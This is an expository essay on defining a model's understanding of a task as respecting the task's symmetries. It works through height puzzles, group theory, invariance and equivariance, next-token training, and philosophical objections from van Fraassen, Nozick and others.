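# What it means for a model to understand a task: respecting symmetry versus pattern-matching

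## Symmetries, tasks and next-token prediction

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and people now use such programs to solve problems in mathematics, logic, science and software. People have long disputed whether a model that solves a problem also understands it. One proposed definition says that a model understands a task when it solves the task in a way that respects the task's symmetries. A symmetry is a change that leaves what matters about a thing the same, and most problems have some. For example, if a problem lists who is taller than whom, reordering the list doesn't change anyone's height. Understanding in this sense is usually contrasted with "pattern-matching", which means answering based on resemblance to examples in the training text.

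### Tasks and their symmetries

In *Test-Time Symmetrization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) tested language models on puzzles like this one: "Ali is taller than Chen. Bo is shorter than Chen. Dana is taller than Ali. Who is the tallest?" The answer is Dana. To make each puzzle, they gave k people (four in this example) a hidden order of heights and stated the k−1 comparisons between neighbours in that order. They then shuffled the statements and worded some with "taller than" and the rest with "shorter than".

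A task is a set of possible inputs together with the correct answer to each. It can be written as a function f that maps an input x, such as the text of a puzzle, to its correct answer f(x), such as a name. The function specifies the answers but not how to find them, so two programs that work quite differently can both compute f. A language model that answers the same puzzles also defines a function, which may differ from f.

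A symmetry of a task is a reversible change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same or changes it in a known way. The puzzle has two obvious kinds. One can reorder the premises, or flip a statement by swapping the names and reversing the comparison, so that "Ali is taller than Chen" becomes "Chen is shorter than Ali". Changing only the comparison word gives "Ali is shorter than Chen", which is a different fact. The puzzle then has no definite answer, because Chen and Dana are both taller than Ali and nothing compares them. If only the word in the last premise is changed instead, the answer becomes Ali.

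Which changes are symmetries depends on the task, not just on the text. If the question were "Which person does the text mention first?", reordering the premises would no longer be a symmetry, even if the premises were worded identically.

Doing one reordering after another gives a third reordering, and every reordering can be undone. Mathematicians call a set of changes with these properties a group. Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022), in *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, give the standard definition. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two members into another member, where:

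- the grouping of a longer combination makes no difference, so (g₁g₂)g₃ = g₁(g₂g₃);
- one member e, the identity, changes nothing when combined with any other;
- every member g has an inverse that undoes it.

A group *acts* on a set of inputs when each element g turns an input x into an input g·x, with e·x = x for the identity e and (g₁g₂)·x = g₁·(g₂·x). The group is defined separately from its action because one group can act on many things. For example, the eight rotations and reflections of a square can act on a picture of a cat or a teapot. Likewise, the six reorderings of a three-item list form the same group whether the list holds facts about height or age.

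The order of two changes can matter. Rotating a picture by a quarter turn and then reflecting it gives a different result from reflecting it first. Reordering facts and flipping them gives the same result in either order, as long as each flip is tied to a particular fact and not to a position in the list.

The orbit of an input is the set of all versions of it that a group produces. Three premises have 3! = 6 orders and, with two wordings each, 2³ = 8 combinations of wordings, so the orbit contains 48 puzzles, all with the answer Dana. For k people, there are (k−1)! orders and 2^(k−1) combinations. With eleven people, a size that Tahmasebi and Weber also used, there are 3,628,800 orders and 1,024 combinations, which give about 3.7 billion ways to write one puzzle. This count assumes that different changes always give different texts. A picture that is its own mirror image has a smaller orbit,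 because reflecting it leaves it unchanged. Since every change can be undone, each puzzle belongs to exactly one orbit.

### Invariance and equivariance

A function is invariant when its output stays the same under every change in the group:

f(g·x) = f(x), for every g in the group and every input x.

The tallest-person task is invariant under reordering and flipping. Counting the objects on a table, an example from Higgins and colleagues, also has symmetries, since the total does not depend on the objects' colours, their positions or the lighting.

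Sometimes the right answer ought to move. Put the puzzle as a multiple-choice question with the options (A) Ali, (B) Bo, (C) Chen, (D) Dana, and the correct letter is D. Now shuffle the options to (A) Dana, (B) Ali, (C) Bo, (D) Chen. The correct letter is A, and a model that sticks to D has named Chen. The letter has to travel with its option, and the word for this is equivariance:

f(g·x) = g·f(x).

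On the left side of the equation, g shuffles the options in the question and f then picks the correct letter. On the right, f picks the correct letter in the original question and g then maps it to that option's new letter. The equation makes sense only if g acts on answers as well as inputs. Invariance is the special case in which g leaves every answer unchanged.

Confusing the two can sharply lower accuracy. Tahmasebi and Weber gave a small open model 500 multiple-choice questions, each with its four options in 16 different orders, and took a majority vote over the 16 replies. The vote was right 94.6 percent of the time when they translated each letter back to the option it stood for before counting, but only 24.4 percent of the time, no better than guessing, when they counted the raw letters.

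The same two equations cover tasks that a prompt defines by example. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that contain a list of labelled cases and one unlabelled case to classify. Reordering the labelled cases doesn't change the correct label for the unlabelled case, but swapping the labels 0 and 1 throughout the list swaps the correct label too.

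Invariance can also arise in stages. Suppose a program first turns each premise into a pair, with the taller person on the left and the shorter on the right, and keeps the pairs in the order of the text. Flipping the wording of a premise doesn't change its pair, but reordering the premises reorders the list of pairs, so this stage is equivariant under reordering. The program then finds the one person who never appears on the right. There is exactly one, because the k−1 comparisons between neighbours name k−1 different people as the shorter. The order of the list doesn't affect this second stage, so the whole program is invariant. Higgins and colleagues give the general rule that an equivariant step H followed by an invariant step F is always invariant, since F(H(g·x)) = F(g·H(x)) = F(H(x)).

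A model that is right on every input has the symmetries of the task. If the model's function m agrees with f everywhere, then m(g·x) = f(g·x) = f(x) = m(x). So a model that gives two different answers within one orbit of the tallest-person task has made at least one mistake, and an examiner can know this without knowing who is tallest. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found such mistakes in language models by reordering premises.

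### Next-token prediction

A language model's training begins with text, not with the function f. The text is cut into tokens, which are mostly words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, splits "I've never tickled an echidna!" into ten tokens, three of them for "echidna". The five larger models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of openly documented models, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. For any stretch of text, a language model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

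The simplest way to get such probabilities is to count how often each word follows each short phrase. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, tried this for English in 1948, but many phrases of only a few words are too rare to count. When Williamson was writing, a Google search found no page containing the words "tickled an echidna". A useful predictor has to give sensible probabilities for sequences that nobody has written. Current models do so with a transformer, a kind of neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random, so the model's output is random at first.

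Training then needs a measure of how bad the predictions are. The probability that the model gives to a whole text t₁, t₂, …, tₙ is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum, the loss:

loss = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)].

Here p(t₂ | t₁) is the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Suppose the training text contains the puzzle followed by its answer, "Dana". If the model gives "Dana" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident errors add the most.

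Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the loss on a batch of text. Gradient descent moves all the parameters a small step that way, then repeats with another batch. Williamson describes a small transformer trained on Shakespeare that produced what looks like random letters after 200 steps and a passable imitation after 2,400. The loss never reaches zero on real text, because no predictor can be certain what a writer will put next. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of the text, a measure of how unpredictable it is.

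The puzzle and its one-token answer come to about two dozen tokens. The loss weights the answer token the same as the others, and nothing in the text marks it as the solution to a problem. Researchers disagree about how much a model must work out to predict such tokens well.

All this is pre-training, and a model fresh from it continues text without necessarily answering anything. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives an example in *How Developers Steer Language Model Outputs*. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", the pre-trained version of OpenAI's GPT-3 may add "(2 points)", as though the question were on an exam. Developers therefore go on to post-training. Instruction tuning trains the model on instructions followed by good responses; it keeps the next-token loss and changes only the text. Reinforcement learning changes the objective itself. The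 model writes a whole attempt, a program or a model of human preferences scores it, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For chess puzzles, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses about the simplest score possible, 1 if every move in the solution is right and 0 otherwise. A similar scheme for the tallest-person puzzle would give 1 for "Dana" regardless of what the model wrote before the answer. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* was pre-trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more tokens of selected text. It then went through reinforcement learning in five domains and a final round of tuning on demonstrations. Present systems have thus learned from rewards as well as from text, and CSET rightly objects to describing them as simply predicting the most likely next word.

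### Memorisation and generalisation

A model memorises when it stores the answers to its training inputs, and generalises when it correctly answers inputs it was not trained on. Either can produce a low training loss, because many functions fit the same finite set of examples.

Suppose the training data contain only one of the 48 versions of the puzzle about Ali, Bo, Chen and Dana. Each of the other 47 could have any of four names as its answer, so 4⁴⁷ functions, roughly 2 × 10²⁸, agree with the one example. Only one of them is right on all 48 versions. A learner that somehow had the symmetry would be left with that function, since f(g·x) = f(x) gives every version in the orbit the one known answer.

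Most of those functions are arbitrary, and no sensible learner would choose them. The rivals that matter are simple. Suppose every puzzle in the training data runs from the tallest person down and always uses "taller than": "Dana is taller than Ali. Ali is taller than Chen. Chen is taller than Bo." A lookup table of the training puzzles, the rule "give the first name in the text", and the two-stage program that looks for the person who is never the shorter one all answer these puzzles correctly. The lookup table fails on any new puzzle. The first-name rule works for names that never occurred in training, so it would get a perfect score on a test in the same style as the training data. But if the last premise is moved to the front, the rule gives Chen instead of Dana. A model can therefore generalise to new names but not to new orders, and a single test score may not show the difference.

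Large networks have enough capacity to memorise their training data instead of finding a general rule. Researchers have trained image classifiers to fit photographs with randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to find. A big enough network could therefore fit a million correctly labelled pictures along with a hundred million randomly labelled ones, and it would then classify the million perfectly but be close to useless on new pictures. So some parameters fit the data but generalise terribly. Gradient descent on real data often finds much better ones, contrary to what older statistical teaching would predict, and Williamson counts this among the mathematical mysteries of the subject.

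Training data that show each input in only one format don't determine how a model handles other formats, and it may make errors on them. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a very small transformer, with 0.8 million parameters, to count the lines in graphs (sets of numbered dots with lines between some of them), always writing the graphs in one standard format. The model made no errors in that format, but its accuracy fell to 85 percent when they renumbered the dots and shuffled the list of lines. When they trained the same model on randomly rewritten graphs instead, it gave the same answer however they wrote the graph.

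## The definition of understanding as respecting a task's symmetries

The idea that a model understands a task when it solves the task in a way that respects the task's symmetries has a formal version. If f(x) is again the correct answer and m(x) the model's, the model respects a group G of the task's symmetries when

m(g·x) = g·m(x), for every g in G and every input x.

"Every input" includes inputs unlike the training data. If a model gives the same answer to every ordering of a four-person puzzle, but its answer to a forty-person puzzle changes with the ordering, it respects the symmetry on only part of the task.

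The equation only requires consistency, so the definition also needs the word "solves". For example, a model that always names the shortest person satisfies the equation but is always wrong. Its answer doesn't depend on the order or wording of the premises, and if Dana and Bo swap names throughout the puzzle, its answer changes from Bo to Dana, as the equation requires.

Conversely, a model that is right on every input automatically satisfies the equation. The equation is therefore informative only about models that make mistakes or whose answers nobody has checked on most inputs, which includes every language model.

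### Answers and internal computation

The phrase "in a way that" is ambiguous. On the output reading, only the model's answers across an orbit matter. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) uses "semantic invariance" for nearly the same idea: consistent outputs for inputs with equivalent meanings. It presents this as a requirement for trustworthy agents, not a definition of understanding.

Checking whether a model satisfies the output reading requires testing more than one wording of a problem. Tahmasebi and Weber proved that two models can behave identically on the original prompt, no matter how many replies are sampled, yet favour different answers when their outputs are averaged over the prompt's orbit, the set of its equivalent wordings. If both models are equally likely, a procedure that uses only replies to the original prompt gets the averaged answer wrong at least half the time.

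The solution reading also covers the internal computation. Let h(x) be the model's internal representation of x, such as the numbers that a layer of a neural network produces. The representation has to change lawfully with the input,

h(g·x) = r(g) h(x),

and the model has to compute its answer from h. Here r(g) is the internal counterpart of the change g. In the two-stage program for height puzzles, h(x) is the list of pairs. When g reorders the premises, r(g) reorders the list, and when g flips a premise, r(g) does nothing.

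The equation uses r(g) rather than g because g acts on text and h(x) is not text. Lutz and colleagues note that even when a network carries out an equivariant algorithm, its intermediate representations may use arbitrary, rotated coordinates. Swapping two names in the text might then appear inside the network as a rotation that mixes hundreds of numbers. The definition also requires the answer to come from h, because a network could contain a representation that satisfies the equation but plays no part in its answers.

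This equation is a weak condition, because any h that gives different values for different inputs satisfies it for some r(g). That r(g) recovers x from h(x), applies g, and encodes the result again. A defender of the definition therefore has to add that r(g) is simple, for example one fixed matrix for all inputs, and that the same mechanism handles the whole orbit, with no separate stored answer for each version. How simple r(g) must be is a matter of judgement.

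*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (2026) reports that different reinforcement-learning algorithms encode fundamentally different symmetries even when they all solve a task optimally. The study also gave a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a labyrinth to navigate, either drawn as a tree in text characters or written as a list of connections. With both prompts, the model had similar internal representations for positions with the same best move. Representations of positions that were interchangeable in the labyrinth's structure were more alike than those of positions merely at the same depth, but only when the prompt contained the drawing, even though both prompts held the same information. These similarities do not by themselves establish that the model uses the representations to choose its moves.

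*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) makes a parallel proposal about people's understanding of models, defining an interpretable model by four symmetries. One is that a person can predict the model's output, meaning that translating the input into human terms and then predicting gives the same result as running the model and then translating its output. The paper concludes that this ability is essential but not enough, because a person may predict what a model does without knowing how it works inside. The solution reading applies the same standard to a model's grasp of a task.

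### Degrees of respect for symmetry

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of a large set of height puzzles correctly. The first gets all 48 versions right for nine puzzles in ten, and gives the same wrong name for all 48 versions of the tenth. The second gets about 43 of the 48 versions right for every puzzle. Only the first model is invariant. The definition is qualitative in that it concerns whether a model's answers agree across versions of a puzzle, as well as how many are right.

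A model can respect a task's symmetries only partially. One model may handle reordered premises but not flipped ones, while another does the reverse, and then neither respects more of the task's symmetry than the other. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) notes that invariances in general have only a partial order, and quotes the philosopher James Woodward, for whom a claim of invariance is incomplete until one specifies the changes it covers. The range of inputs matters too, since a model may be consistent on short puzzles and erratic on long ones.

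Finally, a model may satisfy the equation only approximately. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, compares the probabilities that a language model gives to the next token before and after a logic-preserving change t:

V(p(· | x), p(· | t(x))) ≤ ε, for every t.

V is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If a model gives Dana 0.9 and Chen 0.1 for one version, and Dana 0.7 and Chen 0.3 for another, the distance is 0.2. The model is exactly invariant when ε = 0.

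Højer's ε is a limit on the worst case. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (2022), which studies models that predict how scenes of objects change, uses an average. Its "equivariance error" is the expected size of the failure when objects are replaced with others. If a model is certain that the answer is Dana on 47 versions of a puzzle and certain that it is Chen on the last, the worst distance from its answer on the original is 1, but the average over all 48 is about 0.02. The average is more useful for judging ordinary use, and the worst case for testing whether the model has the symmetry at all.

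### Changing the answer when the problem changes

A model that answers "Dana" to everything is perfectly invariant under reordering and flipping. Its fault is that it also answers "Dana" when someone else is tallest. The definition therefore needs another requirement:

if f(x) ≠ f(x′), then m(x) ≠ m(x′).

A model that fails this requirement shows excessive invariance, meaning it gives the same answer after a change that should have altered it. The model that names the shortest person also fails the requirement. If Dana and Ali swap names, the right answer changes from Dana to Ali, but the model still answers Bo.

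The term comes from work on image classifiers. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) compared a classifier with an oracle, such as a human judge, who supplies the correct label. A nuisance change leaves the oracle's label the same, and a semantic change alters it. A classifier can therefore fail by reacting to nuisance changes or by ignoring semantic ones. Research had concentrated on classifiers that react to tiny, irrelevant changes, but Jacobsen and colleagues argued that ignoring relevant changes was as much of a problem.

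They demonstrated this with a network that they could run backwards. They combined the network's class scores for one image with all its other internal values for a second image, then computed the input that would produce this combination. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. They also trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10. It reached 100 percent accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They traced the problem to the training loss, which rewards a classifier for finding some features that predict the label but not for using all the relevant ones.

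Making a model less sensitive to irrelevant changes can also make it ignore relevant ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examined classifiers hardened against every alteration below a certain numerical size. Some alterations that small change what a person sees in the picture, and the classifiers ignored those too. The size of a change was a poor guide to whether it mattered. Under the definition, more invariance is better only when the changes are symmetries of the task.

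*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang, 2026) tested language models on 30 valid mechanics problems, each paired with a version that a changed value or assumption made physically impossible. A model had to mark each problem "solved" or "cannot solve". Three recent models failed to reject the impossible version in 12 of 90 replies. In 11 of the 12, the model pointed out the flaw and answered a corrected problem, but still marked the impossible one "solved". This is excessive invariance if the answer is the status line, which failed to change, but not if it is the explanation, which did change. Yang later retested four models with a "flawed" option and a request to explain the defect. Rejections rose significantly in three of the four, but three of the four also solved fewer of the valid problems.

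Word order is a simpler case. *Exploring Group and Symmetry Principles in Large Language Models* (Imani and Palangi, 2024) cites two captions that use the same words to describe different pictures, "an old person helping a young person" and "a young person helping an old person". A model that ignored word order would do well at identifying which objects a caption mentions but would fail to match these captions to their pictures.

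### The argument for the definition

The case for the definition has three premises. First, knowing what matters to a problem is knowing what can vary without mattering. Second, a solution built on that knowledge generalizes to unseen cases. Third, generalizing for that reason is much of what people mean by understanding.

The best-known support for defining a problem's relevant features by what can vary is in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), by the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen, which Lopez-Paz quotes at length. In van Fraassen's account, an argument from symmetry first isolates the features of a problem that are relevant to its solution, which is equivalent to defining the transformations that leave the problem essentially the same. It then applies what he calls the great Symmetry Requirement, that "problems which are essentially the same must have essentially the same solution". The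 solution must therefore be a rule that depends only on the relevant features.

For height puzzles, the relevant feature is the ordering of the people. Someone who knows the ordering can say which rewritings preserve it. Conversely, someone who knows all the rewritings that preserve it can sort the puzzles into classes, and the ordering is whatever the members of a class share. This requires the complete set, since someone who knows only that the order of the premises is irrelevant has learned little about height. The equivalence also concerns only which problems go together, so a person could have a complete list of the classes without the concept of being taller. Robert Nozick, another philosopher in Lopez-Paz's survey, held that understanding a thing requires knowing both the transformations that leave it unchanged and those that change it. His view is a reason to keep the requirement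 about changing answers. With that requirement and the complete set of rewritings, the premise is sound as a claim about what a solver must be able to tell apart, but less convincing as a claim about what the solver must have in mind.

We can partly prove that such solutions carry over. Four given names allow 24 orderings by height and 48 ways to write each, so there are 1,152 height puzzles. If we add renaming to the puzzle's symmetries, all 1,152 lie in a single orbit, so a model that satisfies the equation and gets one of them right gets all of them right. Dawes, Segert and colleagues (2025) make the same argument for functions in general in *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition*. They add that extrapolation far beyond the examples is possible only for functions with a known symmetry, "at least on the basis of group-theoretic structure alone". The qualification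 matters because someone who already knows a function's formula can extrapolate without knowing any of its symmetries.

Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, tested the idea on two old challenges to neural networks. In one, they trained networks to copy five-digit binary numbers using only even numbers, which end in 0, and then tested them on odd ones. An ordinary network copied 12 percent of the odd numbers correctly, because training never adjusted the connections from the final digit, which was always 0 in training. A convolutional network, which applies the same connections at every position, copied all of them.

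In the other challenge, the network had to tell sequences like "ga ti ga" from sequences like "ga ti ti", and the test used words absent from training, such as "wo fe wo". The ordinary network scored 45 percent, about chance. Mitchell and Bowers then shared the connections across words, so that replacing one word with another moved the internal pattern without otherwise changing it. The new network made its decision by taking the maximum over all words, and it scored 100 percent. Its design matches the solution reading, with the shared connections as the equivariant step and the maximum as the invariant step that follows.

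The test sequences had no active inputs in common with the training sequences, so resemblance between them cannot explain the success. Mitchell and Bowers call this generalisation beyond similarity, where a transformation connects the new case to the old one even when the two share no features. Their results support the claim that a solution with the right symmetry carries over to new cases. But Mitchell and Bowers chose the symmetries and built them in, so the results do not show whether a network would find the right symmetry by itself.

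A symmetry extends an answer only to cases in the same orbit, and reordering or renaming cannot turn a four-person puzzle into a five-person one. The task must also actually have the symmetry. *Harnessing the Symmetry of Convolutions for Systematic Generalisation* (Mitchell and Bowers, 2020) points out that names are arbitrary, unlike measurements. A rose could have any name, but a network that treated all blood-pressure readings as interchangeable would miss the distinctions that matter.

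The remaining premise is that carrying over for this reason is much of what people mean by understanding. This is a claim about how people use a word, so one can only test it against cases. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn imagines a student who prepares for an arithmetic test by memorising sums. Few people would say that this student understands addition, even with good marks. A student who lines up the digits and carries when necessary can add any two numbers, and seems to understand addition much better. These two cases support the premise. Freeborn then adds a student who can also derive the carrying procedure from how place value works. This student understands more than the one who only follows the procedure, though both give the same answers to every sum and so respect the same symmetries on the output reading.

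An example in Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, connects that extra understanding with symmetry. If two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product: 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and 5 × 13 = 65 = 8² + 1². School algebra proves it through the identity

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)².

This proof is correct, but Avigad finds that it leaves the result mysterious. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i² = −1. Replacing i by −i throughout keeps the arithmetic of these numbers valid, so the replacement is a symmetry of the number system. Multiplying a + bi by its mirror image a − bi gives a² + b². The symmetry implies that the mirror image of a product is the product of the mirror images, and the theorem follows in one line. Both proofs cover every case, but Avigad reports that the second typically gives readers an "aha moment". This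 favours the solution reading, since the proofs differ only in how they reach the result. However, this is a single example, and Avigad thinks understanding consists of abilities to think and reason, of which using a symmetry would be only one.

Højer denies that we can infer reasoning from invariance. On Højer's account, a language model's invariances are statistical regularities learned from its training data, and neither the architecture nor the training objective guarantees them. A defender of the definition can accept all of this about present models and conclude that they understand many tasks only in part. The remaining dispute is whether a model with a full and exact set of invariances would still lack something. The premise allows for this, since it covers only "much of" what people mean by understanding.

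### Earlier versions of the idea

No named author seems to have stated the definition explicitly, so it is best treated as a position with several antecedents. Van Fraassen's requirement is a principle for solving problems, and Mitchell and Bowers offer a theory of generalisation. Freeborn's phrase "symmetry-respecting algorithmic understanding" comes closest in wording, but it describes one small network that had learned modular addition. Freeborn's own criterion for understanding is unification, meaning that one simple structure governs the whole domain. Imani and Palangi write that preserving the group properties of addition "suggests" a model understands it well, so they treat symmetry as evidence of understanding rather than its definition.

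The general association between learning and invariance is much older. The idea that neural networks succeed by finding representations that discard irrelevant variation goes back to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, according to *The Complexity of Explaining Neural Networks Through (group) Invariants* (Ensign, Neville and colleagues, 2017). *Knowledge as Invariance* (2020) argues that progress towards AI systems with knowledge depends on how invariant they become, especially at higher levels of abstraction.

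The most developed earlier version of this idea concerns language. Compositionality is the principle that an expression's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. In 2020 Gordon and colleagues proposed that compositionality is a form of equivariance. They used SCAN, a task in which a model translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Swapping "jump" and "walk" in a command should swap the two actions in the output. If a network has this symmetry and can translate "walk twice", it can also translate "jump twice", even if it has only ever seen "jump" alone.

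*Generalized grammar rules and structure-based generalization beyond classical equivariance* (2024) reports that the network Gordon and colleagues built could solve most SCAN tasks. *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) enlarged the orbits, so that one command could generalise to exponentially many new ones, where earlier equivariant models reached only a constant number. But the two SCAN tests that earlier work had solved through equivariance each needed a group of only two elements, a swap and the identity, according to *Efficient Model-Agnostic Multi-Group Equivariant Networks* (2023). An off-the-shelf model has also performed perfectly on SCAN without generalising compositionally, so a high score is weak evidence of compositionality. The proposal works well for exchanging one word for another of the same kind, but less well for explaining how words combine, because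 no exchange of words describes what "twice" does to "jump".

### Structure that is not symmetry

Carrying in addition shows the difficulty. In 27 + 15, the units add up to 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. The units 6 + 6 and 9 + 9 also produce a carry of 1, so carrying is not reversible, because the carry doesn't determine the digits. Addition does have symmetries: raising one of the numbers by x raises the sum by x. A model that respects this symmetry for all whole numbers and gets 0 + z right for every z gets every sum right. But unlike carrying, the symmetry doesn't provide a method for adding written digits.

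Dawes and colleagues connect carrying to the symmetry of addition. They compare the digits of a number to the hands of a clock, where the hour hand moves on when the minute hand passes 60. A carrying rule links each digit to the next in a similar way. The rule is valid only if the digits then behave exactly like whole numbers, so that (x + y) + z = x + (y + z) still holds. In bases above 2 they found several valid rules, and neural networks learned some of them much more easily than others. A defender of the definition can therefore say that carrying makes the symmetry of addition hold across digits, and that a model which respects the symmetry on numbers of every length must have something equivalent to carrying.

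Recursion, which applies a rule to its own output, is harder to fit into this definition. Putting an "a" at each end of the palindrome "dod" gives "adoda", and the step can be repeated forever. It can be undone only on strings that have an "a" at each end, so such steps do not form a group. Mitchell and Bowers trained recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time and keep a memory, to complete palindromes of 15 to 25 symbols. On palindromes of 29 to 37 symbols, a standard network completed a median of 36 percent correctly. A network that treated all its memory slots alike, passing symbols up and down them like plates in a stack, completed 100 percent. This symmetry was between places in the network's memory, not between problems. It was also not sufficient alone, because the design had to limit the network to adding and removing symbols at one end of the stack.

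Causal order is different again, because swapping cause and effect changes the claim. Rain wets the ground, but wetting the ground doesn't bring rain. Lopez-Paz suggests capturing this through invariance across environments. Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the amount of random noise e in X₁ and Y varies from place to place. The best prediction of Y from X₁ multiplies it by 1 everywhere, while the best prediction from X₂ multiplies it by e²/(e² + ½), which is 0.67 where e = 1 and 0.95 where e = 3, so only the relationship from cause to effect is the same everywhere. Lopez-Paz helped devise a training method based on this principle, invariant risk minimisation, but acknowledges that there is little evidence it beats ordinary training. That counts against the method more than the principle, but nobody has shown that the principle is easy to apply.

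The defender's general remedy is to drop the demand that changes be reversible. Let T be a set of changes t, each with a known effect t′ on the answer, and require

m(t(x)) = t′(m(x)), for every t in T.

Adding "Eve is shorter than Bo" to a height puzzle never changes who is tallest, but it makes the puzzle longer, so it belongs to no group acting on puzzles of a fixed size. It also turns a four-person puzzle into a five-person one, which renaming and reordering cannot do.

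This remedy goes too far if T contains, for every problem x₀, the change t that replaces the current problem with x₀ and its answer with f(x₀). The equation then just means that m answers every problem correctly, and the definition becomes "a model understands a task when it always gets it right". A defender of the definition therefore has to restrict T to changes that one can describe without knowing the answers. Four are enough for height puzzles: reordering the premises, flipping a premise, renaming the people, and adding someone shorter than a person already mentioned. Given the correct answer to one puzzle about two people, these changes determine the answer to a puzzle of any length.

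## Which task and which transformations the definition refers to

Whether a model respects a task's symmetries depends on which task we mean and which changes we allow. The writer of a height puzzle fixes both in advance, which makes this dependence easy to miss. Most questions people ask language models come with no list of allowed changes, so someone has to supply one.

### The circle

A change is admissible if it leaves a problem essentially the same. Reordering the premises of a height puzzle seems admissible because the answer should not change. But if "admissible" means only that the answer should not change, an examiner has to know the right answers before choosing the changes, and could simply mark the model against them.

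*Symmetry and Equivalence* (Belot, 2013) describes an extreme form of the problem in physics, where a solution is a possible history that obeys a theory's laws. If every reversible change that turns solutions into solutions is a symmetry, then swapping any two solutions and leaving the others alone is a symmetry. If solutions related by a symmetry also represent the same physical situations, then any two solutions represent the same situations, and the theory can no longer be used to distinguish one system from another.

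Swapping any two of the 288 height puzzles whose answer is Dana also preserves every answer. So if every answer-preserving change is admissible, all 288 lie in one orbit, even though they describe six different orderings of the people.

Mathematicians avoid the absurdity by requiring a symmetry to come from a smooth change to the theory's own variables, such as positions and times, which rules out arbitrary reshufflings of whole histories. The counterpart for puzzles is to allow only changes that apply one rule to every text, such as "exchange these two names". But Belot notes that there are several useful notions of symmetry, with none settled on, and is cautiously pessimistic that any of them links exactly the histories that represent the same physical situation. A formal restriction therefore removes the absurd cases but doesn't settle which of the remaining changes should count.

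A list states the same facts in any order, so in a height puzzle we can know that order doesn't matter without knowing who is tallest, and the circularity does no harm. The circularity matters more when nobody has an independent account of what is relevant. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, informally describe a spurious correlation as a model's dependence on something that "an analyst thinks shouldn't matter". Their example is a program that rates the sentiment of a sentence and changes its rating when the subject's gender changes, which is a fault only if the analyst is right that gender shouldn't matter.

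### Nozick's reply and its critics

Nozick faced the same circularity in *Invariances* (2001), where he defines an objective fact as one that is invariant under all admissible transformations. In the passages Lopez-Paz quotes, Nozick says no one can know the admissible transformations in advance. Investigators start with the phenomena and the invariances people have evolved to notice. They use a provisional list of transformations to identify candidate facts, use new facts to revise the list, and repeat until theory, facts and transformations fit together.

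When physicists adopted relativity, they changed both the transformations between moving observers and the quantities they treated as invariant. Classical mechanics treated the length of a rigid body as the same for every observer, however fast the observer moved. Under relativity's Lorentz transformations, length varies, but c²t² − d² stays the same, where t and d are the time and distance between two events and c is the speed of light.

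The same can happen with a task. Suppose an examiner treats "Ali is not taller than Chen" as a rewording of "Chen is taller than Ali". Careful solvers will answer the two versions differently, since Ali and Chen might be the same height. The examiner should then remove the change from the list instead of marking the solvers down. On Nozick's account, the circle resembles the ordinary one between theory and evidence, where either can correct the other. A verdict about understanding is therefore provisional, and when a model's answers conflict with the list, the conflict alone doesn't show which is wrong.

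In The New York Review of Books, Colin McGinn called the book's choice of transformations arbitrary. Nozick counts a bottle's shape and colour as objective because they stay the same when the bottle is moved. But denting or painting a bottle may leave its position unchanged, and McGinn asks why that doesn't make position objective and shape and colour subjective. *Objectivity as Independence* (Reutlinger, 2021) adds that the account makes objectivity too easy to attain. Reutlinger's political convictions would stay the same if a grain of sand on Mars moved, but that hardly makes them objective. The remedy is to state which kinds of fact are supposed to stay fixed, and over which alternatives.

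The definition of understanding avoids part of McGinn's objection, because a task already determines that its answer should be invariant. Reutlinger's objection still applies, because a model that solves a puzzle equally well on Mondays and Tuesdays has an invariance that nobody would call understanding.

### Nature and society as guides

One might hope that the subject matter would settle the list. The mathematician and physicist Hermann Weyl, who defined objectivity as invariance under a group, thought that physicists have to discover the group by studying nature. In a lecture of the late 1940s, which Scholz (2015) analyses in *Weyl’s search for a difference between ‘physical’ and ‘mathematical’ automorphisms*, Weyl proposed starting from the group and working out from it which relations are objective, because in real space "neither the axioms nor the basic relations are given". (An automorphism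 is a symmetry of a structure.)

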